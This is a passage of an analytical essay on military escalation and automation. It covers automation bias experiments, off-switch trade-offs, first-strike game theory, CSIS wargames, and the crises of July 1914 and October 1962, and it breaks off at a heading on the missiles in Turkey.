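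Leininger (1989) confirmed this result but found that escalating bids can make sense in a more general version of the game. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, removed the spending limits. When a dollar is sold in five-cent steps, one of their equilibria has the bidder who is behind raise nine times in ten and otherwise quit. Once two bidders are bidding this way, there is about a 14 percent chance that the winning bid will exceed a dollar. But no equilibrium brings the auctioneer more than a dollar on average, so calculation alone doesn't explain the bidding at Shubik's parties. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the bidders may fail to coordinate, since the game has many equilibria, including one in which the first five-cent bid wins.

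An automated agent may fail to reverse course because it looks only one step ahead and because its score penalises quitting. Builders can fix the first problem with better planning and the second with a spending limit. A machine might keep to a limit better than a person would. Ødegaard and Zheng point out that a bidder who plans to quit at a certain price may change his mind when the bidding reaches it, whereas builders can make a program's limit impossible to revise. But an agent scored only on resolve has no reason to set its own limit, because stopping there would count as yielding.

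### Too fast to stop

Like the Phalanx gun, several other weapons can fire without waiting for a person. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on autonomous weapons, lists the US Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries and loitering munitions like the Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into enemy radars. Someone can supervise these weapons but may not have time to stop a particular shot.

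During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, though it might have been prevented by working communications, which the battery lacked because its equipment was still in transit. In the first 30 days of combat, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter. Mistaking one sortie in 4,000 for a missile would have produced about ten false targets, more than the number of real ones. According to Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft.

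Builders accept the risk that a system will act before a supervisor can stop it because a crew that waits may die. That argument applies to shooting down an incoming missile but much less to retaliation, which can usually wait. A supervisor who is too late to stop the first shell can still stop the second, unless the system fires its whole response at once or the other side's machines have already responded. Speed is therefore a serious obstacle to reversing course mainly where builders let a system retaliate as quickly as it defends.

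### Deferring to the machine

Time to intervene helps only if the supervisor is willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed.

In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people acted as drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked as containing enemies and others civilians, and had to remember how one of them was marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Each person then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

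When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and 61.9 percent of their decisions about whether to kill went against their first identification. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, which is little better than chance. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Reassuringly, people who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies.

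In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 future US Army officers at West Point to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, they switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. These figures understate the problem because they include many trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

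Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it is a poor measure of distrust. A more useful result is that cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

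The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with some knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more deferential to AI.

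The gap between the robot experiment and the aircraft experiments probably depends largely on whether people could check their answers. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, but the drone operators had only their memory. A colonel who gets both a recommendation and the map behind it from the same system is closer to the drone operators' position. None of these experiments tested someone trying to halt an attack already under way, when the pressure to go along with the system could be greater.

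*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that an organisation's training and doctrine can build in automation bias or reduce it. Patriot units in 2003 tended to default to the automated settings. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, warned that with a poorly trained crew an automated system is "de facto fully automated".

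### Bargaining in private

A president whose audience costs have risen with every speech may still be able to settle quietly. Borland's president could offer, through a neutral ambassador, to move the guns back in return for an unpublished apology. Arland's president could then tell voters that the guns moved because Arland stood firm, while Borland's president calls the move routine maintenance.

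A border system that can only broadcast warnings and fire shells cannot make such an offer. Everything it does is visible to the other side, and much of it to the public. Its government can bargain for it, but only if the government can make the system follow the deal. Leys draws on Schelling's point that coercion requires believable assurances as well as believable threats. Arland has to believe that the shelling will continue if it refuses and stop if it agrees. The negotiations failed because the submersibles could not be reached, and Arland no longer believed that agreeing would stop the shelling.

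The simplest remedy is to keep the system under the control of whoever negotiates. Builders could also let the two sides' systems exchange coded messages, so that Borland's system could offer to hold fire until six in the morning if the patrol starts walking. Arland would need a reason to trust that offer, such as a record of earlier offers that Borland's system had honored.

### The off-switch dilemma

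An off-switch would remove several of these obstacles, but it may also weaken the threat. Borland's rule deters Arland partly because nobody in Borland can override it out of fear. Leys applies the same logic to weapons that would strike North Korea automatically after an invasion. For South Korea to believe that Washington wouldn't call them off, the weapons would have to cut all contact with American commanders once they decided to strike.

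How much an off-switch weakens a threat depends on what the rival could gain. Suppose Arland gains *g* by crossing a line and loses 10 if Borland punishes it. Unlike in the chicken game, Arland keeps its gain even if it is punished. If the chance of punishment is *q*, crossing is worth *g* − 10*q* on average, so Arland does not cross when *q* is above *g*/10. The table compares a rule that Borland cancels eight times in ten, leaving a 20 percent chance of punishment, with one that nobody can cancel.

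| Arland's gain | Chance of punishment needed to deter | Rule cancelled eight times in ten | Rule nobody can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10% | Arland stays out | Arland stays out |
| 5 | More than 50% | Arland crosses | Arland stays out |
| 12 | None is enough | Arland crosses | Arland crosses |

When the gain is 1, the off-switch makes the rule much safer without weakening Borland's deterrence. If the sensor gives a false report once in 10,000 days and the off-switch cancels eight out of ten false triggers, the chance of a mistaken response over ten years falls from 31 percent to about 7 percent.

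When Arland gains 5 by crossing, the off-switch weakens the threat, but Borland could restore it in other ways besides making the rule irrevocable. It could cancel less often. It could also raise the punishment from 10 to 30, so that a 20 percent chance of punishment means an expected loss of 6, though mistakes would then do three times the damage. Or it could reduce what Arland gains by crossing, for example by fortifying the valley.

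These numbers are based on Borland cancelling real and false triggers equally often, but an off-switch is meant to let an officer cancel the false ones. If the officer in charge cancels 95 percent of responses to false triggers and 30 percent of responses to real crossings, only 5 percent of false triggers lead to a response. Arland still faces a 70 percent chance of punishment, which deters it even when it would gain 5. The dilemma is severe only when officers would also cancel responses to real crossings because they fear what would follow. That is most likely with nuclear weapons, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

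Arland could also attack the off-switch by threatening the officer who controls it or hacking the link that carries the order. Leys notes that commanders may cut a weapon off from wireless communication to protect it from hackers, which makes it harder to control. But if nobody can cancel the punishment once Arland's soldiers have crossed, they have less reason to leave, because they will be punished whether they stay or go. A switch that works only when they withdraw would keep the threat and let them avoid punishment by leaving.

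Making the rule irrevocable helps deter a rival only if the rival's gain is large but still smaller than the punishment, the rival expects the other side to cancel the punishment too often, and no less drastic way of strengthening the threat would work. The rival must also believe that the rule is irrevocable. Even then, the benefit of the extra deterrence must outweigh the harm from mistakes that nobody can stop.

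### Whether people do better

People do not reliably reverse course when they should. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* studies online auctions in which people pay a nonrefundable fee for every bid. In more than 2,000 auctions for cash, the auction company took in an average of 204 percent of the cash's value. Leaders in a crisis can become trapped in much the same way, especially as their audience costs rise.

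People sometimes overrule an automated system that is right. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule against firing on any aircraft that Aegis identified as civilian would have saved the passengers.

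People have also held back when a simple rule would have triggered an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to force it to the surface. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recounts that the crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, in heat of up to 45°C, and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes that it could fire without asking Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, decided that this wasn't a real attack and refused to give the consent that Soviet procedure required. An automated system set to fire in response to explosions close to the hull would have launched the torpedoes.

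Speed is the obstacle most specific to machines, because no human crew can start and finish an exchange of fire in seconds. Failure to consider an explanation that nobody planned for is also a much worse problem with a fixed rule than with a tired officer, who can at least ask what the other side is doing. Automation bias is a human tendency to defer to machines, and the cadets' results suggest that training can reduce it. The other obstacles are mostly design choices. Builders can include a rule for stopping, avoid scoring every concession as a loss, and leave the government able to negotiate and keep its word. Governments have less control over the equivalent faults in a leader who is too proud to concede.

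## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

The crew of the B-59 thought they were already under attack, but fear of a future attack can also start a war. Suppose the quarrel over the bridge has led both Borland and Arland to put long-range missiles on alert. Neither wants a war, but Borland's missiles stand in the open, and Arland could destroy most of them by firing first. Borland's generals therefore have a reason to fire while they still have missiles. Arland's generals can see this, which gives them a reason to fire quickly too.

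Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other is about to strike. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has much to gain by adding to its arsenal. One can improve while the other gets worse. If Borland moves its missiles into deep silos, Arland has less reason to strike in a crisis but more reason to spend the next ten years building missiles that can destroy silos.

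Strategic stability is a broader term than crisis stability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses it for a balance of power in which countries see no need to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. They could still choose to fight over something they consider a core interest.

Crisis instability also differs from a feedback loop, which can grow even if neither side gains by firing first. Missiles in the open create an incentive to strike first before anyone has fired. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and the controllability of escalation as two separate variables. The two problems need different remedies. If Borland hit back less hard, the exchange at the bridge would die down, but Borland's missiles would be just as exposed.

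### Reciprocal fear

Suppose Arland and Borland each lose nothing if both wait. A side that waits and is struck loses 10. A side that strikes loses 4, because some of the enemy's missiles survive to retaliate. For simplicity, assume this loss is the same even if the enemy was also about to strike. If Borland thinks Arland will strike with probability *q*, waiting loses Borland 10*q* on average. Striking is therefore better for Borland when 10*q* is more than 4, which means *q* is above 40 percent.

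Now suppose Arland keeps its missiles on submarines that Borland can't find. Most would survive a first strike, so Borland would lose 8 by striking and should wait unless *q* is above 80 percent. Air Force Magazine made the same case for survivable forces when it introduced Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in 1960, calling for missiles that didn't have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

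These sums treat *q* as a fixed fact about Arland. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, points out that game theory was meant to deduce such probabilities from the situation instead of assuming them. Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The result is a Stag Hunt, a game in which both sides like peace best, but each would rather attack than wait if it expects the other to attack. It is stable for both to wait, and also for both to attack.

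Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial fear could lead two rational players into war, growing through a "multiplier" as each side worried about the other's worries. As O'Neill describes the model, each side starts by fearing that the other will attack irrationally.

A made-up example shows how fear of an attack can grow. Each side thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other has an irrational leader who will attack regardless. A rational leader loses between 2 and 6 by striking first, with every value equally likely, and the other side doesn't know the exact figure. Rational leaders therefore strike once the chance of an attack passes a threshold, which ranges from 20 to 60 percent depending on their loss. At 25 percent, the eighth of rational leaders with the lowest thresholds would strike, and counting them raises the chance of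 an attack to 34 percent. At 34 percent, more than a third of rational leaders would strike, which raises the chance to 52 percent. Repeating the calculation raises it to 85 percent and then to 100.

If the chance of an irrational leader were 15 percent instead, no rational leader would strike, and the feared chance of an attack would stay at 15 percent. Survivable forces also keep that chance from growing. If rational leaders lose between 6 and 10 by striking first, their thresholds for striking start at 60 percent, so none of them would strike over a 25 percent chance of an attack.

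Automation could make this worse even if the machine reasons correctly. A leader who loses 4 by striking first, and who thinks only one step ahead, would estimate the chance of an attack at 34 percent and wait. A program that carried the same reasoning through every step would estimate it at 100 percent and strike. Its estimate would be right if Arland's decision-makers reasoned the same way, but disastrously wrong if they were people who had stopped at the first step.

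### Adding an automatic launch rule

Suppose Arland installs a rule that launches its missiles automatically when its sensors detect an attack, and Borland knows about it. If the rule works in time, Arland launches its full force before Borland's missiles hit the empty silos. Assume Borland then loses 10, as much as if Arland had struck first. If the rule works nine times in ten, Borland's expected loss from striking first is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or 9.4, and its threshold for striking first rises from 40 to 94 percent. If Arland's missiles could have survived a first strike without the rule, the threshold rises only from 80 to 98 percent.

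The rule can also fire when nobody has attacked. The sensor that erred a hundred times as often in a crisis had a 26 percent chance of a false trigger over thirty days. This is part of the chance that Borland will be hit if it waits, but it hardly matters while the loss from striking first is 9.4. If Borland believes it can disable the rule first, for instance by hacking the launch link, that loss falls back to 4. A 19 percent chance of a deliberate attack, added to the chance of a false trigger, is then enough to justify striking first.

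An automatic rule might also fire every missile when a president would have held some back. If that raises Borland's loss from 10 to 16, and Borland can disable the rule by striking first, Borland's threshold for striking first falls to 4/16, or 25 percent. The table shows how high the chance of a deliberate attack must be before Borland should strike first. The second and fourth rows leave out false triggers.

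| Arland's launch rule | Arland's missiles are vulnerable | Arland's missiles can survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| Launches in time nine times in ten | 94% | 98% |
| Borland can disable it, 26% chance of a false trigger | 19% | 73% |
| Borland can disable it, fires everything | 25% | 50% |

The rule therefore makes a first strike less attractive only if Borland believes it can't disable the rule. The benefit is large for a country with vulnerable missiles but small if the missiles can survive a strike. Even where the rule discourages a first strike as intended, a false trigger starts a war without anyone deciding to strike, so two countries could have almost perfect crisis stability and still face a one-in-four chance of nuclear war.

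Better sensors would help, but on a fixed budget, reducing false alarms usually means missing more real attacks, as with the rule that required two sensors to agree. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes this as a choice between mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane and mistaking an attacking plane for a seagull. A rule that requires launching within minutes needs a sensor that rarely misses an attack, so it will tend to produce more false alarms.

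High thresholds may also make smaller wars more likely. If Arland is sure that Borland won't risk a nuclear strike, it may feel free to seize the valley with tanks. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) describes a debate among scholars over whether the nuclear tests of 1998 prompted the Kargil war between India and Pakistan a year later or the war happened in spite of them. In Europe, NATO deliberately gave up some crisis stability to deter an invasion. According to O'Neill, it justified its intermediate-range missiles partly by their tendency to turn a conventional war there into a global nuclear one, which it called "coupling".

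### What Powell proved

So far Borland could only wait or strike. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studies games in which a state can also submit, ending the crisis by giving the other side what it wants. He proves that any game meeting four general conditions is completely stable, even if striking first gives an advantage. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book, complete stability means that the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero.

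This result is strong but applies to a limited class of games. O'Neill notes that Powell's game has complete information, so each side knows the other's options and payoffs. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a crisis that fails one of them may still be stable. Powell concludes that theorists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors, but he doesn't claim that real crises are safe.

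A much simpler case than Powell's shows why submitting can matter so much. Suppose Borland can submit by giving up the valley, at a loss of 2, after which Arland has no reason to attack. Striking first would lose Borland 4, so it should submit rather than strike, however likely an attack seems. Arland can work this out, so it needn't fear that Borland will attack out of panic. If Arland can submit on the same terms, Borland needn't fear a panicked attack either, and both can wait.

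This works only if Borland loses less by submitting than by striking, and if submitting ends the danger. If Arland attacks anyway with probability *r*, Borland loses 2 + 8*r* on average by submitting. Once *r* is above 25 percent, Borland would do better to strike.

A machine that can only hold or launch cannot submit. If only Borland uses such a machine, peace can still last. Arland would rather submit than strike, so the machine has no reason to launch first, provided its estimate of Arland's behavior accounts for this preference. But Arland now has to make all the concessions, and could avoid this by installing a similar machine. If neither side can submit, the 40 percent threshold applies to both again, and each side's fear of attack can raise the other's. Each side removes the option to submit for the same reason the driver throws out the steering wheel, which is to make the other side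 yield.

A reputation-seeking agent might have the option to strike first and never use it. Submitting costs it 2 + *R*, where *R* is its penalty for yielding, so it prefers to strike only when *R* is above 2. It would still prefer to submit at the *R* of 0.33 calculated earlier for an ordinary capitulation, but at the 4.6 for a territorial dispute it would rather strike first than give up the valley.

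If Arland keeps secret whether its system can submit, Borland can't rule out an attack, and the game no longer has complete information. Other changes to the game can also overturn the result. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two more elaborate versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could change from no pre-emptive strike to a pre-emptive strike, depending on the game's structure and payoffs.

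Complete stability is also harder to guarantee when there are more nuclear powers. Powell shows that a crisis among *M* powers is completely stable if the threshold for striking first is above (*M* − 1)/*M*. The threshold must therefore exceed about 67 percent for three powers, 75 percent for four and 80 percent for five. An 80 percent threshold would be high enough for three or four powers but not for five. A 40 percent threshold would be too low for any of these groups, though war wouldn't necessarily follow.

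### Would AI make a first strike more tempting?

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that countries are more likely to automate in risky ways when they fear losing their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. They also thought careful automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. In his 2026 article, Horowitz still finds both the pessimistic and the optimistic case plausible, and tries to work out when each applies.

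The pessimists' most direct argument is that surveillance could expose a country's hidden missiles. Drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow seas could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. A country that thought an enemy could find its missiles might feel it had to use them early.

Optimists reply that finding a missile is much easier than destroying it. If a truck carrying a missile drives off at 50 kilometres an hour just as an enemy launches a strike that takes thirty minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres when the strike lands. The attacker would have to track every truck continuously and send new positions to weapons already in flight. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching even a few narrow passages would take a huge number of sensors.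 The optimists seem right about the difficulty, but a government acts on what it believes about its own forces, so an exaggerated report of Arland's tracking ability could frighten Borland as much as an accurate one.

The two sides also disagree about early warning. Pessimists worry that the software could make mistakes in situations its training didn't cover, that an enemy could fool it, and that armed forces might trust it enough to remove the watch officers who could catch its mistakes. Optimists hope that recognizing a launch faster would give leaders more time to think, which would make a hasty response to a false alarm less likely.

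CSIS adds to the optimists' case by arguing that, because wars are rare, a system trained on past data would tend not to treat an unusual troop movement as the start of one. But Horowitz points out that builders would have to use simulated data to train a system that detects nuclear attacks, since there are almost no real examples. If half the simulated cases are attacks, the system could treat attacks as common, even though they are rare, unless the builders correct for it.

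Machines that made conventional war much faster could increase the pressure to strike first, even if nobody automated nuclear weapons. A government that feared losing before it could decide what to do might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or give commanders advance permission to fire them. Optimists answer that nuclear war plans already account for the possibility of a quick conventional defeat. Horowitz finds this less convincing where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one could damage the other.

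Much of the disagreement is about how sensibly armed forces will behave. Optimists expect them to test dangerous systems thoroughly and expect leaders to resist giving up control over nuclear weapons, while pessimists expect hurried decisions and too much trust in machines. Russia's Poseidon, a planned nuclear-armed underwater drone, complicates the optimists' view. An unmanned weapon that stayed at sea for years might make retaliation more certain, but nobody would be aboard to notice a mistake. Horowitz calls the Russian case "admittedly a large caveat", though it is uncertain whether the system exists or how close it is to deployment.

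He argues that the danger changes over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves, and he expects AI to do the most harm to strategic stability at this stage. After some failures they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. With experience, trust should come to match performance. The danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

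Horowitz thinks a country's choices about nuclear automation depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A confident country has little reason to accept unreliable automation. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to accept it. Autocratic governments may also want automation because they distrust their own soldiers, and a machine won't disobey an order to launch.

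The calculations for Borland and Arland support the point about confidence. An automatic rule that worked nine times in ten raised the rival's threshold by 54 points when the missiles were vulnerable, but by only 18 when they could survive an attack. So the countries most likely to want such a rule are those whose rivals already stand to gain the most by striking first, and those rivals would also have the strongest reason to look for a way to disable it.

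The stages are harder to use as a forecast. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and an accident can set back adoption. Two rivals could also be at different stages at the same time, so a cautious government might face an overconfident one. He limits his analysis to algorithms built for a specific task, so it applies well to a missile detector but not to an agent that can follow broad instructions and decide how to carry them out.

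### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS ran two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, all of whom had at least ten years' experience. They played Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The players were randomly assigned to two groups, and Purple had the same forces and made the same moves against both. One group's intelligence briefing described how capable Purple's AI was, while the other group knew that Purple used AI but not how or how well. The experiment therefore tested the effect of not knowing how capable a rival's AI is, rather than the effect of the AI itself.

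There were three rounds:

1. During a tense standoff, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure.
2. Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's advisers. Players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's military network to attack.
3. Purple attacked widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players again chose a military response.

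In the first round, the two groups didn't differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful they were on average. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response 10 times, compared with 4 for the other group. Those who didn't know chose the third of six levels 23 times, compared with 14, apparently to test what Purple could do.

The groups also didn't differ significantly in which parts of Purple's network they attacked, or in how likely they thought their responses were to lead to nuclear war. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that it could prevent a larger war later.

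CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 14 or 15 players. If the true rates of choosing a forceful response were 30 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other, a standard test on groups of that size would detect the difference only about one time in five. The third-round result is also uncertain because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. Six independent tests at the usual 5 percent standard would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive.

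The design also left out most of the ways automation could make a first strike tempting. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did, so its AI couldn't misread them. No group faced a rival without AI, a comparison CSIS recommends for future games. Both countries also had a second-strike capability, the condition under which Horowitz expects the least trouble. A version in which Green believed its missiles were vulnerable would better test the pessimists' case.

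In their discussions, players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to attack the systems that helped its leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Some players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse. CSIS warns that blinding a rival could even set off an automatic nuclear response. A launch rule like Perimeter's treats lost communications as one of the signs that the leadership is dead, even if Green meant the attack to buy time.

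## What past crises show about rules, reputation and backing down

Leaders and officers in past crises made choices similar to those of the players in the CSIS games, but with real weapons and against enemies who weren't following a script. None had handed the decision to a machine, but some had fixed a response in advance, and others had come to see their country's reputation as the main thing at stake. In each case it matters who could call off the response, what information changed the course of events and how much time there was.

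| Episode | Rule or reputation at stake | Who could call it off | Information that mattered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, July 1914 | German plan to attack France first in any war with Russia | The Tsar and the Kaiser | Telegrams between capitals | Hours to days |
| Cuba 1962, lost spy plane | Expected strike on the missile site responsible | Kennedy | Signs of nuclear weapons in Cuba, a reply due from Moscow | About a day |
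| Cuba 1962, submarine B-59 | Instruction to use a nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull | Officers aboard | American signals | Minutes |
| Vietnam 1965 | America's reputation as a guarantor | Johnson | No news changed the course | Months |
| Soviet early warning, September 1983 | Duty to report a detected attack | Petrov and his superiors | Very few missiles on the screen | Minutes |
| NATO exercise, November 1983 | Pressure to match a Soviet alert | US officers in Europe | Very little | Days |
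| Syria 2013 | Obama's red line on chemical weapons | Obama | Votes in London and Washington, a Russian offer | About three weeks |

### July 1914

In 1914, European governments mobilised by calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by train, on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its Schlieffen Plan sent most of the army against France first. The plan allowed six weeks to defeat France before the army turned east (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). Once Russia began mobilising, each day Germany waited used up part of those six weeks, so Russian mobilisation worked much like an event that meets a pre-set criterion.

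Leaders also overrated the value of moving first. Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. In the earlier missile example, if Borland wrongly expected to lose 10 from being struck, instead of 5, it would strike first at a 40 percent chance of attack when it should wait until the chance reached 80 percent.

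Tsar Nicholas II showed that a leader could still stop the process. He signed an order for general mobilisation on 29 July. That evening he received a telegram from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, and cancelled the order as his officers were about to send it. He allowed only a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary. His generals had no proper plan for this and warned that it would disrupt any later general mobilisation. The next afternoon he gave way and approved the general order again.

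The Kaiser had a similar experience on 1 August. Germany had just ordered its own mobilisation when its ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany left France alone. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. By his own account, Moltke replied that he couldn't, because the deployment had taken a year to prepare and changing it would produce a crowd of hungry armed men instead of an army. Wilhelm still ordered a halt on the border with Luxembourg. A small party had already crossed, and other soldiers drove after it to say there had been a mistake. Late that night a telegram from King George V showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British, and Wilhelm let Moltke go ahead.

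The British historian A.J.P. Taylor called this "war by timetable", arguing that the plans left leaders with no real choice. Trachtenberg, the historian who found no major role for audience costs, objects that leaders knew mobilisation was dangerous when they chose it. The Russians knew that general mobilisation would very probably bring in Germany, and the Germans knew what their own plan required.

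Other evidence suggests that German leaders chose war. At a "war council" in December 1912, they discussed postponing any general war until they had enlarged the army and widened a canal to take their biggest warships. The canal was ready in the summer of 1914. A contributor to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) argues that the same men then carried out a carefully prepared plan, though other historians doubt that the council decided much. Trachtenberg agrees that Germany fought a preventive war, one meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. But according to H-Diplo/ISSF, which publishes scholarly reviews on international security, he finds many parallels in Russian and French thinking.

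Trachtenberg has the stronger argument. Both monarchs could stop their armies, and both did for a few hours, but neither had a workable alternative. The German staff had stopped preparing an eastern deployment in 1913, so when Wilhelm wanted one, the closest Moltke could offer was to finish deploying in the west and then move troops east. Even a rule that is easy to halt can be hard to give up if its designers have prepared nothing to replace it.

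### The spy plane over Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. He discussed what to do next with a group of advisers called the ExComm and secretly taped the meetings. The recordings are unusually candid because, according to Welch and Blight in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only Kennedy and possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew about them.

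American U-2 spy planes were photographing the sites from high altitude, within range of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. On 23 October the group agreed on a plan in case it lost one. According to JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), if the plane had clearly met with hostile action, Kennedy could expect his advisers to recommend an immediate strike on the site most likely to be responsible. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could order the strike himself only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of a hostile Cuban act was very clear. The group had settled its advice in advance but left the decision to Kennedy, although popular histories often describe the plan as a decision to destroy the missile site responsible.

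Four days later, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, later published the conversation that followed in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987). McNamara wanted to attack the site the next morning. Kennedy asked whether to announce the strike beforehand or just carry it out, as if he had already decided to attack. But he then pointed out that destroying one site would leave the next pilot exposed to all the others, and he asked whether the Cubans claimed to have shot the plane down.

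In the end, Kennedy waited. According to the official record, Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, the response would depend on whether the next day's flights met opposition, and on replies from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and from U Thant, acting head of the United Nations. JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that Kennedy rejected the advice of General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to attack the site the next day.

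Taylor gave the other chiefs the usual argument for a pre-set criterion. He told them that retaliation ought to be as wise on the 27th as it had been on the 23rd, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, which add that he was misremembering what the chiefs had said. General Earle Wheeler, the head of the army, answered that new photographs made him fear there were nuclear weapons in Cuba, and that Khrushchev might fire one. The group didn't have those photographs when it made its plan on the 23rd, so a machine that struck the site automatically would have acted on a judgment that was four days out of date.

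The chiefs and Kennedy were both less restrained than this suggests. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, opposed hitting a single site because he thought the risks far outweighed the gains, but the chiefs also recommended a major air attack on Cuba by 29 October, followed by an invasion. Kennedy disliked what he called half doing it. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records him saying that the air force should destroy the anti-aircraft sites if the Cubans fired on American planes again and he had heard the result of U Thant's talks. He might have held back for only another day or two.

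That day was valuable because the ExComm had misread the attack. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's permission, but one official said a Russian crew couldn't have fired by accident, and Llewellyn Thompson, the group's expert on the Soviet Union, thought Moscow was raising its demands and its level of violence together. An immediate strike would have killed Soviet soldiers to punish Khrushchev for a decision he hadn't made, and might have pushed him into defending it.

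On the same day, another American U-2 strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. If the Soviet Union had followed a rule to launch when an American aircraft approached, the error could have started a war.

### The missiles in Turkey

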